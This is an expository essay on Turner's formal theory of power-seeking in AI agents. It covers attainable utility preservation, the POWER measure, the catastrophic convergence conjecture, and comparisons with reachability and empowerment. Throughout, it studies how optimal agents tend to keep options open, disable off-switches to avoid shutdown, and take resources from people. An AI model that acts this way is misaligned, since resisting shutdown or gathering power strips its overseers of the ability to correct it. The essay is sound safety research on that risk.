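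Answering this question explains only part of AUP's success. If most goals favour staying on, a penalty based on a few random goals will probably increase when an agent disables its off-switch. But this doesn't show that people care about the abilities an agent loses by breaking a vase.

### Where the definition of power came from

In the preprint, Turner informally defines power as the ability to achieve goals in general. He credits the definition to *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), which describes power as "a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals". The phrase comes from the paper's summary of Omohundro's argument that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power.

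Cohen and colleagues designed an agent with no incentive to gain power in the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and it maximizes reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. Any influence it has on the outside world comes too late to earn it more reward. Because they wanted to remove the incentive, Cohen and colleagues did not need a scale for ranking positions by power, which Turner needed to compare states.

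The 2018 post contains a longer version of the definition, which Turner also attributes to Cohen and his co-authors. Their paper came out in May 2019, so he probably had an earlier draft or added the quotation afterwards. The quotation includes the observation that the Spanish verb *poder* means "to be able to", and Turner adds the French *pouvoir*. He repeated the point about French on AXRP as evidence that his definition matches how people use the word "power". This evidence covers only part of ordinary usage, because people also speak of having power over somebody, and the definition doesn't mention anybody else.

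The definition resembles what philosophers call a dispositional view of power, which Faridun Sattarov has discussed. On this view, power is a capacity that someone has whether or not they use it. Attainable utility fits this view because it measures what the agent could achieve if it tried. But the December 2019 preprint doesn't cite Sattarov, so there is no sign that Turner started from this view.

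A value function gives the value of every state for one goal. Turner credits earlier researchers with noticing that value functions seem to contain important information about the environment. Among them, David Foster and Peter Dayan studied how optimal value functions behave across a range of goals in 2002, and Tom Schaul and colleagues worked on approximating value functions in 2015.

He turned this observation into a theorem. In a finite environment without chance, the optimal values for as many goals as there are states (four in the robot's room) can be enough to reconstruct which states lead to which, and therefore how the whole environment works. But the theorem can't explain why only five random goals were enough to catch the side effects in a gridworld with dozens of states.

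### Impact as a change in what people can achieve

Turner connected AUP and power much more closely in *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of fifteen posts that he began in July 2019 on the forum LessWrong, under the username TurnTrout. He placed the post on power before the ones on AUP, so readers meet AUP as a response to the danger of power-seeking, although he had published the AUP paper first.

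Turner begins the series by asking what makes an event a big deal for somebody. Turner answers that the event changes how well they believe they can get what they want. Rearranging distant stars that nobody can reach would be an enormous physical change, but it would have almost no impact in this sense.

Turner distinguishes value impact, which matters only to agents with particular goals, from objective impact, which matters to agents in general. Winning a lottery has objective impact because money helps with many goals. An asteroid strike does too, because it leaves most agents less able to do almost anything.

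Turner calls the attainable utilities of all kinds of goals, taken together, the *attainable utility landscape*. Suppose a settler is choosing a place to live. Fertile soil raises the attainable utility of farming, and a clean river raises that of having water to drink. If a stranger seizes the settlement and hires guards, the soil and river stay the same, but the stranger can now farm there instead of the settler. The landscape therefore depends on whose abilities are being considered. Similarly, flooding a forest makes it harder for deer to survive there but easier for fish.

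### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner used these ideas to explain why a mistake in an AI system's goal might be disastrous. He said on AXRP that Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect bad results from a faulty goal, but doesn't explain why they would be bad enough to kill everyone. He thought power-seeking was a large part of the answer, and stated this idea as the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of ..."

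Turner defines a catastrophe as an event that destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants. He calls a goal aligned if all its Blackwell-optimal policies do what people want. A Blackwell-optimal policy is one that remains optimal as the discount rate γ approaches 1, so the conjecture concerns very farsighted agents.

Turner rests the conjecture on two premises:

- If people still have control over the future, they can still achieve reasonably good results in the long term, so no catastrophe has happened.
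- Realistically, an agent has an incentive to take that control away only if doing so helps it achieve its own goal.

The first premise would fail if human goals were very fragile. For an agent that values only worlds in which nobody has ever tied a shoe, a single tied shoe is a catastrophe. Turner argued that human goals aren't this fragile, because people have many sources of value and can usually build something good after a loss if they have enough time, energy and resources.

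He included "tend to" because he knew of exceptions. A goal for which doing nothing is the only optimal policy is unaligned but harmless. A goal of hurting people leads to catastrophe even without any incentive to seek power. An AI system could also mismanage a power grid and set off a nuclear war. The conjecture concerns a single capable AI system and doesn't cover what might happen if many people deployed similar ones.

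A commenter objected that readers could draw a stronger conclusion from the wording than it supports. People teleported to the moon tend to die because they lack oxygen, but oxygen alone wouldn't necessarily save them. Likewise, removing an agent's incentive to seek power might leave other causes of catastrophe. The commenter suggested a version closer to Turner's meaning, that if a goal isn't evil and its optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. Turner needs this stronger version to argue that limiting power would prevent catastrophes.

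The theory of POWER supports only part of the conjecture. In the preprint, Turner proves results about when a single agent's optimal policies tend to seek power, and he leaves formal treatment of several agents to future work. The conjecture also requires that people lose control when the agent gains it. Turner argued for this informally, using two agents that are each rewarded for their own power. Even if their reward functions are identical, each gains by defeating the other, because most of the goals that either might pursue need resources the other could take. This is plausible when resources are scarce, but he didn't prove it.

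Turner later added a warning to the post. He now considers it a mistake to treat a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, because rewards change what a system learns during training and the system may not end up pursuing them. The conjecture is about policies that are optimal for a reward function, and a trained system may not follow such a policy.

### Acting without gaining power

If power-seeking causes the catastrophes, designers could prevent them by removing the incentive for it. In Turner's conceptual version of AUP, an agent receives its task reward minus a scaled penalty for how much its actions change its power. He told readers not to equate this version with any formula they might already know. People could ask such an agent to make paperclips or paint a car pink, provided it didn't gain power.

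A paperclip maker of this kind shouldn't build many factories or copy itself. Turner also didn't want it to do nothing, which would be safe but useless. He hoped it would make narrow improvements to paperclip production, which help with little else. He wanted a penalty that was easy to specify and discouraged catastrophes while still allowing reasonable plans. He thought the concept met these requirements, but acknowledged that turning it into a working method was a separate problem.

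The instruction not to gain power fits the large-scale case that Turner feared, but not the side effects in the gridworlds. In the Options gridworld, pushing the crate into the corner reduces the agent's own abilities, so the agent should avoid losing power.

In both cases, the agent's abilities stand in for people's. In 2018, Turner wrote that it would be complicated to measure what humanity can achieve, and that using the agent's attainable utilities led to better behaviour anyway. On AXRP, he explained that this substitution makes sense if people can still correct the robot and the robot can still do the right thing, because there is then a limit to how much people can lose. The robot's abilities are partly theirs, so they have a reason to want it to keep those abilities. If the robot escapes their control and takes resources they need, its abilities grow as theirs shrink.

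On AXRP, Turner proposed a default policy for environments that lack a real no-op and where the main danger is that an agent will break things. The agent's actions would be compared with those of a policy that always seeks as much power as possible. In Options, such a policy would go around the crate. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that in the real world it would accumulate resources, which hardly counts as inaction, and Turner agreed that nobody should use it there. Filan suggested a default that merely maintains power. Turner thought this was probably better, but he expected either default to fail the sushi test. Both would favour keeping the sushi on the belt, because letting it go closes off an option.

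AUP's original penalty covers both cases because it counts gains as well as losses. In the gridworld ablation, penalizing losses was enough to protect the crate and the person, but preventing the agent from escaping shutdown also required penalizing gains.

Turner had described both effects in one example in 2018. An agent that expects people to shut it down is penalised heavily for disabling its off switch, while one that expects to stay on is penalised for shutting itself down, because it would lose its abilities. In each case, the penalty discourages the agent from changing what would have happened without its intervention. The designers don't have to work out in advance whether gaining or losing power is the greater danger.

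But the same penalty discourages gains people would welcome. Turner accepted that a conceptual AUP agent probably couldn't secure the future by itself, since stopping other people's dangerous AI systems would require power. By 2021, he also leaned against the view that utility maximization offers a clean way to stop an agent from wanting to take power, though he still saw some promise in penalizing large increases in the agent's ability to achieve its main goal.

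## The definition of POWER, and how it differs from reachability and empowerment

Turner informally defines power as the ability to achieve goals in general. This leaves open how to compare two situations when each is better for some goals. POWER compares them by averaging over goals drawn from a *reward distribution*, which assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions.

### From the value of one goal to an average

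In the robot's room, the attainable utility at Start was 7.5 under random goal A and 8.4 under random goal B, so the average over these two goals is 7.95. Averaging over the whole reward distribution $\mathcal{D}$ instead gives the *average optimal value*:

$$V^*_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right].$$

In the 2019 preprint, Turner drew each state's reward independently from a single distribution between 0 and 1. The published paper also allows other distributions with bounded rewards, and the choice of distribution can change the results considerably.

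Turner found two faults in the average optimal value as a measure of control. It includes the reward of the present state, though the agent has no control over already being there. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a terminal state gives an average reward of 1/2 per step, so its average optimal value is 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at γ = 0.99 and 500 at γ = 0.999, even though the agent is equally unable to leave in all three cases.

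POWER corrects both faults:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

For the terminal state at γ = 0.9, subtracting the present reward leaves 4.5, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.5. The result is the same at every other γ. The factor 1 − γ turns a discounted total into a weighted average of the reward per step. Dividing by γ compensates for the first remaining reward arriving one step late.

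The equation for optimal value from the vase example allows a shorter form:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s',\gamma)\right]\right].$$

POWER includes only the value available from the next state onward, so two states from which the agent can move to exactly the same places have the same POWER, even if one of them gives much more reward itself. With IID rewards, which have the same distribution in every state, the corrections don't change which of two states ranks higher, because they subtract the same average reward from both and multiply by the same constant.

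The maximum is inside the average over goals, so the agent learns its goal first and then chooses the best action for it. If the order were reversed, the agent would have to choose one course of action for all goals. With IID rewards, it would expect the same average reward everywhere, and having more options wouldn't help.

### Values between one half and one

When rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is often the expected maximum of several draws. A terminal state offers one draw, so its POWER is 1/2. If the agent can instead move to either of two states and stay there, it will choose the one with the higher reward, so POWER is the expected maximum of two draws. Both draws are below a number $x$ with probability $x^2$, which gives an expected maximum of 2/3. For $n$ draws, the expected maximum is $n/(n+1)$, so each further option adds less than the one before.

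An agent that can either stay where it is or step to a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately, has POWER below 2/3. For half of all goals, its own state has the higher reward, so the agent stays and collects 2/3 on average. For the other half, the neighbour has the higher reward, but the agent can be there only every second step. A very patient agent then collects the mean of the two rewards, which is 1/2 on average. Its POWER is halfway between 1/2 and 2/3, at 7/12, or about 0.583. At γ = 0.9 it is slightly higher, about 0.588, because the agent visits the neighbour first, so that higher reward is discounted less.

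With IID rewards, the lowest possible POWER is the average reward of a single state, which the agent has when only one future is possible. The highest is the expected maximum reward over all states, which the agent has if it can reach any state in one step and stay there. In the robot's room, which has four states, these bounds are 1/2 and 4/5 for uniform rewards. The two outside states have POWER 1/2 and Beside has 2/3. Start's POWER approaches 4/5 as γ approaches 1, because the robot can stay in any of the four states. At γ = 0.9 it is slightly lower, about 0.79, because the robot needs two steps to get outside with the vase whole.

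POWER can be above zero even for an agent that can do nothing. Turner writes in the preprint that a deactivated agent has no power, yet with uniform rewards its POWER is 1/2. This doesn't matter when all states have the same average reward, because the minimum POWER is then the same everywhere. But if the distribution gives Out-whole an average reward of 0.9 and Out-broken an average of 0.1, their POWER is also 0.9 and 0.1, although the robot can do nothing in either state. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects to POWER partly for this reason. He requires a measure of power to track an agent's ability to change outcomes, whatever the value of the outcomes it can reach. He also objects to needing a distribution over rewards when the person whose power is being measured has one set of preferences.

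### POWER-seeking actions

Turner and his co-authors compare actions by the average POWER of the states each could lead to next. The action with the higher average *seeks more POWER*. At Start, going around the vase seeks more POWER (2/3) than going straight through it (1/2). The no-op seeks more than either, because it leaves the robot at Start. "Seeking" here describes the result of an action, so an agent can seek POWER without wanting it.

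Turner and his co-authors show that optimal policies don't always seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. In one of their environments, an action that leads to a POWER of 3/4 is optimal for a third of goals, while one that leads to a POWER of 2/3 is optimal for the other two thirds. This also happens in the robot's room. For a very patient robot with uniform random rewards, the no-op at Start is optimal only if Start has the highest reward, which is true for a quarter of goals. Going around is optimal for half of them, even though it gives up POWER.

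Whether an agent should maximize POWER depends on when it learns its goal. Turner imagines an agent "airdropped" into an environment before its goal is drawn. It should choose to land in the state with the most POWER. An agent that already has a goal can pursue it directly, and many goals don't require passing through that state. Turner and his co-authors therefore needed separate theorems to show when optimal policies tend to seek POWER.

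POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every goal. It seems wrong to say that a lottery player has the power to win just because some choice of ticket would win. Turner and his co-authors illustrate this with two rooms and an enormous number of actions. In the left room, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. In the right room, one action leads to a second terminal state, one leads to a third, and all the others lead to the first. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the right room has a POWER of 3/4 and the left room 2/3. But an agent that is unlikely to find the two rare actions is better off in the left room, because it effectively has only one option in the right room.

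They propose a variant for such agents that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the policy the agent would choose. In the same environment, an agent that starts outside both rooms and acts at random scores 1/2 on this variant. It scores 3/4 once it knows every route except the two rare ones, and 5/6 once it knows them all. The agent gains power by learning, while the environment stays the same. Ordinary POWER is 5/6 throughout, so it measures what the environment permits rather than what a particular agent can do there.

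### What reachability leaves out

A simpler way to measure an agent's options is to count the states it can reach, perhaps giving less weight to distant ones. This measure can also be expressed in terms of attainable utility. An indicator goal gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, so how well the agent can do at it depends on whether it can reach that state and how soon. *Conservative Agency* treats relative reachability as a special case of AUP with one indicator goal for every state, and caps each attainable utility at 1 so that it behaves like discounted reachability.

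In the preprint, Turner objects that reachability does not account for how long the agent can remain in a state. The earlier agent, which can stay put or visit a neighbour, can reach the same two states in the same number of steps as an agent that can stay in either place. Any measure based on reachability therefore gives them equal scores. At γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.588 for the first agent and 0.667 for the second.

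The cap causes this loss. Without it, an agent that can stay in a goal state collects 1 on every step, and one that can visit only on every second step collects about half as much. But even without the cap, each indicator goal concerns only one state, so these goals can't show whether the agent can get two good things one after the other or has to choose between them.

Turner also rejects several standard network measures. Counting a state's connections captures only the agent's next move. Closeness centrality, which measures how near a state is to all the others, fails for the same reason as discounted reachability.

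### Empowerment and its horizon

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures an agent's control without referring to goals. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes its original purpose as giving an agent a motivation of its own that could lead to more complex behaviour. The idea is to treat the environment as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the message it sends, and the state some steps later is the message that arrives. Empowerment over $n$ steps is the capacity of this channel:

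$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(a_1,\dots,a_n;\, s_n),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that the final state reveals about the actions on average. The maximum is over all ways of choosing action sequences at random.

When each action has a certain outcome, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*). In the robot's room, both outside states have 0 bits and Beside has 1 bit. Start has about 1.6 bits over one step, because it has three possible next states, and 2 bits over two or more steps. Here empowerment ranks the states in the same order as POWER, but unlike POWER it is zero when the agent has no choice.

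Turner and his co-authors object that somebody has to choose $n$, because the agent's discount rate doesn't determine it. Letting $n$ grow indefinitely doesn't always solve this. Suppose an agent moves to one of two states, returns to where it started, and repeats this forever. Its empowerment is 1 bit when $n$ is odd, because it can end up in either of two states, and 0 bits when $n$ is even, because it always ends up back at the start. Empowerment therefore has no limit as $n$ grows, while POWER converges to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

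They also object that empowerment can overlook differences in control. In a simplified version of their example, a robot enters a left or right corridor and then a left or right room, where it stays. In the first layout, each corridor leads only to the room on its own side. In the second, each corridor leads to both rooms. If the goal rewards the left corridor and the right room, the robot can get both rewards in the second layout but only one in the first. Empowerment is still 1 bit at every horizon in both layouts, because the robot can be in either of two corridors after one step and in either of two rooms after any larger number of steps.

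In the preprint, Turner considered summing discounted empowerment over all horizons, which would give a finite answer for the agent that keeps returning to its starting point. This sum can't distinguish the two layouts, though, because their empowerment is equal at every horizon. Indicator goals can't distinguish them either, since the robot can reach any single corridor or room equally well in both.

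In the AUP paper, Turner and colleagues also objected to a suggestion by Amodei and colleagues to penalize an agent's empowerment to limit side effects. They wrote that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", but gave no example. Adding a duplicate action doesn't change the maximum over action sequences, so it doesn't affect empowerment. But if designers split one action into two smaller ones, the agent gets less far in $n$ steps, and its empowerment over that horizon can fall even though its real options are the same. POWER has some of the same problem, since γ also applies per step, but designers can adjust γ when they change the length of a step.

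### Empowerment over whole paths

Turner and his co-authors concede that empowerment can be adjusted to handle their examples. They suggest measuring how much the agent's actions reveal about its whole path when it follows a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state. They still consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes because it is built from optimal values. Turner repeats both points in his thesis.

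The table compares the measures for uniform rewards and γ = 0.9. Path empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different paths that such fixed rules produce.

| Situation | Empowerment at any horizon | Path empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.500 |
| Stay, or move for good to a neighbouring state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Stay, or visit a neighbour that sends the agent back | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.588 |
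| Two corridors, each leading to one room | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.651 |
| Two corridors, each leading to both rooms | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.667 |

The adjustment separates the two corridor layouts, as Turner and his co-authors intended. But it still doesn't distinguish an agent that can stay in either of two states from one that can stay in only one of them, because both agents have two possible paths. Path empowerment depends on how many futures the agent can choose between, whereas POWER depends on how good the best of those futures is for each goal.

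In other cases, an extra option raises path empowerment but not POWER. Suppose an agent that has moved to the neighbouring state can also come back. It now has a third path, alternating between the two states, so path empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 1.6. POWER at the starting state remains 2/3, since alternating is never better than staying in whichever state has the higher reward. Turner calls such a path dominated and compares it to taking half chocolate and half bananas when you like one of them more. The way back is worthless to an agent whose goal is fixed, but it would be valuable to one whose designers might correct its goal after it had moved, which is the situation AUP was meant for. The way back raises POWER only at the neighbouring state, from 1/2 to 2/3.

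Empowerment researchers don't seem to have replied to this comparison directly, but they were already working on related weaknesses. Standard empowerment is *open-loop*: the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance. Salge and colleagues report that Capdepuy had shown in 2010 how to calculate a closed-loop version, in which the agent can react to what happens. In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra showed why this matters when outcomes are uncertain. In their grid world, an agent in the centre that followed a fixed sequence was more likely to be reset the longer the sequence was, so open-loop empowerment was highest in a corridor in the corner. When the agent could react to each state, empowerment grew with the square of the number of steps and was highest in the centre. POWER avoids this error because optimal value assumes an agent that reacts.

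Later work also made empowerment less dependent on one final state at one horizon. Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, use directed information, a version of mutual information for exchanges with feedback. Their definition lets the researcher choose any window of actions and any window of observations, as *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) describes. An assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) maximizes a discounted sum of a person's influence now and at later states. But *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still starts from the older form, with open-loop actions and a single future state, and mentions sequences of states as a possible generalization.

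The measures also differ in how researchers can calculate them. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that empowerment has no equation linking the value of one state to the values of its neighbours, so each state is a separate optimization problem. Optimal value has such an equation, which makes it easier to calculate for any one goal. But POWER requires an average over all goals, and Turner considers exact calculation infeasible except in very small environments.

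Oberman describes POWER and empowerment as different ways of reducing the set of futures an agent can bring about to a single number. If one state offers every future that another offers and some more, no reasonable measure should rank it lower, though a measure may rank the two equally, as empowerment does with the corridors. Reasonable measures can rank two states in opposite orders only when each state offers a future the other lacks. Oberman compares a wealthy person who can't leave the house with a poor one who can go anywhere. Which of them has more power depends on how much each kind of future counts, and one has to decide that first.

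Empowerment counts all distinguishable futures alike, so maximizing a person's empowerment can leave them unable to achieve any of their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows this for the most generous form of empowerment, which is measured over whole paths and with feedback. In its example, a robot decides which of a person's controls will work. The person wants to enter one of four rooms, and there are also seven switches unrelated to these goals. If the robot enables only the switches, the person has 9 bits of empowerment over three steps and can't achieve any goal. If it enables only the way to the rooms, the person has about 3.7 bits and can achieve every goal with certainty. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment will therefore enable the switches.

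POWER with uniform random rewards would lead to the same choice. The switches have 128 possible settings, and each counts as a separate state with its own random reward. As γ approaches 1, the person's POWER approaches 128/129, or about 0.99, with the switches enabled, but only 5/6 with the rooms enabled, because the person can stay in any of the four rooms or at the starting point. Averaging over goals favours the rooms only if those goals depend little or not at all on the switches.

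## Which goals are averaged over: the reward distribution

The example of the switches and the rooms shows that every POWER value depends on the choice of goals. Turner changed that choice twice between AUP and the published theory.

### From thirty goals to a whole distribution

In the gridworlds, AUP used a sample of 30 goals with uniform random rewards. In the 2019 preprint, Turner replaced the sample with an expectation over all possible goals. He also allowed any continuous distribution between 0 and 1, but still required IID rewards.

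Continuity matters because it gives exact ties a probability of zero. Turner illustrates this with an agent that can take three paths. If each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, one path is optimal for 10/24 of goals and the other two for 7/24 each, at every discount rate γ. With uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the favoured path's share is (3 − γ)/6, so it falls from a half to a third as the agent becomes more patient. The 0-or-1 rewards are an exception to Turner's theorem that some choices are optimal for more goals than others only where such shares change with γ.

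The requirement of identical distributions matters more. Without it, Turner wrote, "we could not prove much of interest", because a sufficiently tailored distribution could make any part of an environment rewarding under most goals. POWER can still be calculated for such distributions, but the result may no longer resemble a measure of control.

In the robot's room, suppose the distribution always assigns a reward of 1 to Out-broken and 0 to the other three states. Out-broken then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, although the robot can do nothing there. Beside has a POWER of 0, although the robot can choose between staying and leaving. Turner and his co-authors acknowledge in the 2021 paper that a terminal state can have maximal POWER in this way.

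### How the distribution changes the ranking

Even two IID distributions can rank states differently. In an example from the preprint, one state lets the agent choose between two terminal states immediately. Another makes it wait one step and then choose among three. With uniform rewards, the immediate choice has a POWER of 2/3 and the delayed choice has

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\cdot\tfrac{3}{4},$$

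so the delayed choice has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3. Turner noticed that the crossing seemed to come earlier when high rewards were scarce. If the probability density falls in a straight line from its peak at a reward of 0 to zero at a reward of 1, the crossing comes at γ = 7/11, or about 0.64. At γ = 0.65, the uniform distribution therefore favours the choice of two and the other distribution favours the choice of three.

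The distribution also affects how often an action is optimal. In another of Turner's examples, an agent can go to a single state and stay, or pass through one state on its way to another where it stays. The longer route gives a weighted average of two rewards, (1 − γ) times the reward on the way plus γ times the final one. With uniform rewards, each route is optimal for half of all goals. Turner then used a distribution in which the probability of a reward below $x$ is $x^2$, which makes high rewards more common than low ones. More than half of single rewards then lie above the mean, while an average of two tends to be closer to it. At γ = 0.5, the single state is therefore optimal for about 53% of goals. The preprint states that the longer route is optimal more often, which doesn't follow from this distribution, but Turner is still right that the choice of distribution affects how often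 each route is optimal.

Averaging also assumes that a unit of value under one goal counts as much as a unit under another. Suppose a carpenter's goal gives a reward of 0.9 per step in a workshop and 0.6 in a greenhouse, while a gardener's gives 0.4 and 0.8. If both goals are equally likely, the greenhouse has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.65. Halving all the gardener's rewards wouldn't change how the gardener should act, but it would lower the averages to 0.50 for the greenhouse and 0.55 for the workshop, reversing the ranking.

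With IID rewards, no goal is deliberately given a larger scale, but individual draws still differ in scale. A goal whose rewards are all close to 0.5 gives every state nearly the same value and hardly affects the ranking. AUP has the same problem because it uses a single SCALE for all goals.

### Counting permutations of a goal

In the 2021 paper, Turner and his co-authors no longer require IID rewards. They start from any bounded reward distribution and compare it with its own permutations. The results about which actions are optimal also hold for unbounded rewards. A distribution can put all its probability on one reward function, so the results apply to individual goals too.

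The simplest permutation swaps two states. Goal A gives 0.3 to Start, 0.8 to Beside, 0.6 to Out-whole and 0.1 to Out-broken. Swapping Beside and Out-broken produces a goal that gives 0.1 to Beside and 0.8 to Out-broken, with the other two rewards unchanged. The door, the vase and the robot's actions stay the same.

The *orbit* of goal A contains the 24 goals that assign the same four numbers to the states in some order. A goal that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has only four goals in its orbit, and a goal that rewards every state equally has one. The orbit of a reward distribution is defined in the same way. If rewards are IID, swapping two states doesn't change the distribution, so the orbit contains only the original.

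Turner and his co-authors say that one quantity is at least as large as another "for most" permutations if every orbit has at least as many versions in which the first is larger as versions in which the second is larger. Ties are not counted. An even split satisfies this definition, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech. An IID distribution's orbit has only one member, which must itself satisfy the inequality, so the preprint's setting is a special case of the later one.

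The table applies this to Beside and Out-broken for six versions of goal A, which keep Start's reward at 0.3 and assign the other rewards in every possible way. Each POWER value is calculated as if that version were the only possible goal.

| Reward at Beside | Reward at Out-whole | Reward at Out-broken | POWER at Beside | POWER at Out-broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
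| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Beside has more POWER in four of the six versions, because from there the robot can stay or move to Out-whole, whichever is better, while in Out-broken it has to accept the reward it gets. Over the whole orbit of 24, the count is 16 to 8 in Beside's favor. The count never adds value from different goals, since each row compares two states under the same goal. This avoids the problem with the carpenter and the gardener, at least when the starting point is a single goal.

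### Why more options bring more POWER

Proposition 6.6 of the 2021 paper generalizes the table. It describes each policy by a list of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. At γ = 0.9, a robot in Out-broken has only one possible list, with 10 discounted visits to Out-broken. A robot at Beside can make 10 discounted visits to Beside, or 1 to Beside and 9 to Out-whole, among other combinations. A policy's value is the discounted number of visits to each state times that state's reward, summed over all states.

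A state $s$ has at least the options of another state $s'$ if swapping some pairs of states turns every list available at $s'$ into one available at $s$. Lists at $s'$ that are never the single best for any goal can be left out. In the robot's room, swapping Beside and Out-broken turns 10 visits to Out-broken into 10 visits to Beside, so Beside has a copy of everything available at Out-broken, plus the way to Out-whole. The proposition is that any such $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most permutations of every bounded reward distribution, at every discount rate.

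The proof pairs up the versions in an orbit. Suppose $s'$ has more POWER than $s$ under some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and let $\mathcal{D}'$ be the same distribution after the exchange. Then

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s) \ge \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s') > \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s) \ge \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}'}(s').$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the agent at $s$ can copy whatever it would have done at $s'$ and collect the same rewards. The middle inequality is the assumption. The right-hand inequality holds because repeating the exchange undoes it, so anything the agent can do at $s'$ under $\mathcal{D}'$ has an equivalent at $s$ under $\mathcal{D}$. Therefore $s$ has more POWER than $s'$ under $\mathcal{D}'$.

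Different distributions remain different after the exchange, so every version that favours $s'$ has its own partner that favours $s$. In the table, exchanging the rewards at Beside and Out-broken pairs the fifth row with the third and the sixth with the first. The second and fourth rows are also partners, and both favour Beside, so more rows favour Beside than Out-broken.

In the preprint, Turner had already used symmetry in a narrower way, proving that two states have equal POWER if a relabelling of the whole environment maps one to the other and preserves all the connections. Proposition 6.6 requires only that one state's options contain a copy of the other's, so it can compare states that are not equivalent. Turner and his co-authors apply it to the two corridor layouts that empowerment couldn't distinguish. The layout in which each corridor leads to both rooms has more POWER for most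 reward distributions, and strictly more for every continuous IID distribution when γ is between 0 and 1.

### More POWER but less often optimal

The proposition compares states, so it doesn't show that most goals favour moving to the state with more POWER. Turner and his co-authors give a separate result for actions. Suppose one action opens up futures that include a copy of those opened up by another, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions. Then the action with more options is optimal at least as often as the other for most permutations. In the robot's room, this favours going around the vase over going through it.

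Without the reachability condition, an action that leads to more POWER can be optimal less often. This explains the earlier counterexample, in which the action leading to a POWER of 3/4 is optimal less often than the one leading to 2/3. From the more powerful state, the agent can eventually reach every outcome it could reach from the other state, plus one more. The extra outcome is best for only a third of goals, and for those the agent should go to the more powerful state. For the other two thirds, the other action leads to the best outcome more directly.

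POWER misses this because it counts the options a state offers without asking whether the agent could already reach them another way.

The counterexample also rules out a general rule that actions that tend to seek more POWER are optimal at least as often under most permutations of the reward distribution. Its reward distribution is uniform and IID, so permuting it changes nothing and its orbit has only one member. The action that seeks more POWER is optimal less often under that member, and so under the whole orbit. Turner and his co-authors conclude that an action can tend to seek more POWER without tending to be optimal.

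In the preprint, Turner linked POWER more closely to the probability that an action is optimal by dividing the POWER of the agent's current state among the paths that start there. A path contributes only under goals for which it is optimal. For a patient robot at Start, POWER approaches 0.8. Going around contributes 0.4, and going straight and the no-op contribute 0.2 each, in proportion to how often each is optimal. Turner proved that with uniform rewards, an action that contributes 100 times as much POWER as another is at least 50 times as likely to be optimal. But because an action's contribution already depends on how often it is optimal, the theorem can't independently establish that agents will prefer states with high POWER.

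### Goals that designers choose

Designers choose rewards for a purpose, so a result about random rewards may not apply to the agents they build. Turner had accepted in 2019 that nobody was likely to give a powerful agent a random goal. His reply to this objection is stronger with orbits, which are sets of permuted versions of a single goal. The theorem shows that, within an orbit, at least as many versions make staying on optimal as make shutdown optimal. This result does not assume that an agent's goal is drawn from a uniform distribution.

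This count still doesn't give the probability that designers will end up with one version rather than another. Turner and his co-authors note that their definition only counts permutations. Designers could consistently choose from the minority, or most versions in an orbit could be goals nobody would write down. Using the count to make a prediction requires a further assumption about how goals come about.

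Much can depend on that assumption, as the robot's room shows. The designers' original reward gives 1 in both outside states and 0 inside. Its orbit contains six goals, one for each pair of rewarded states. At γ = 0.9, going straight is optimal and going around isn't for two of the six, and the reverse is true for another two. Both actions are optimal for one goal, and neither is for the last, because the robot should stay at Start. The theorem permits this even split, so in this orbit it gives no reason to expect the robot to spare the vase.

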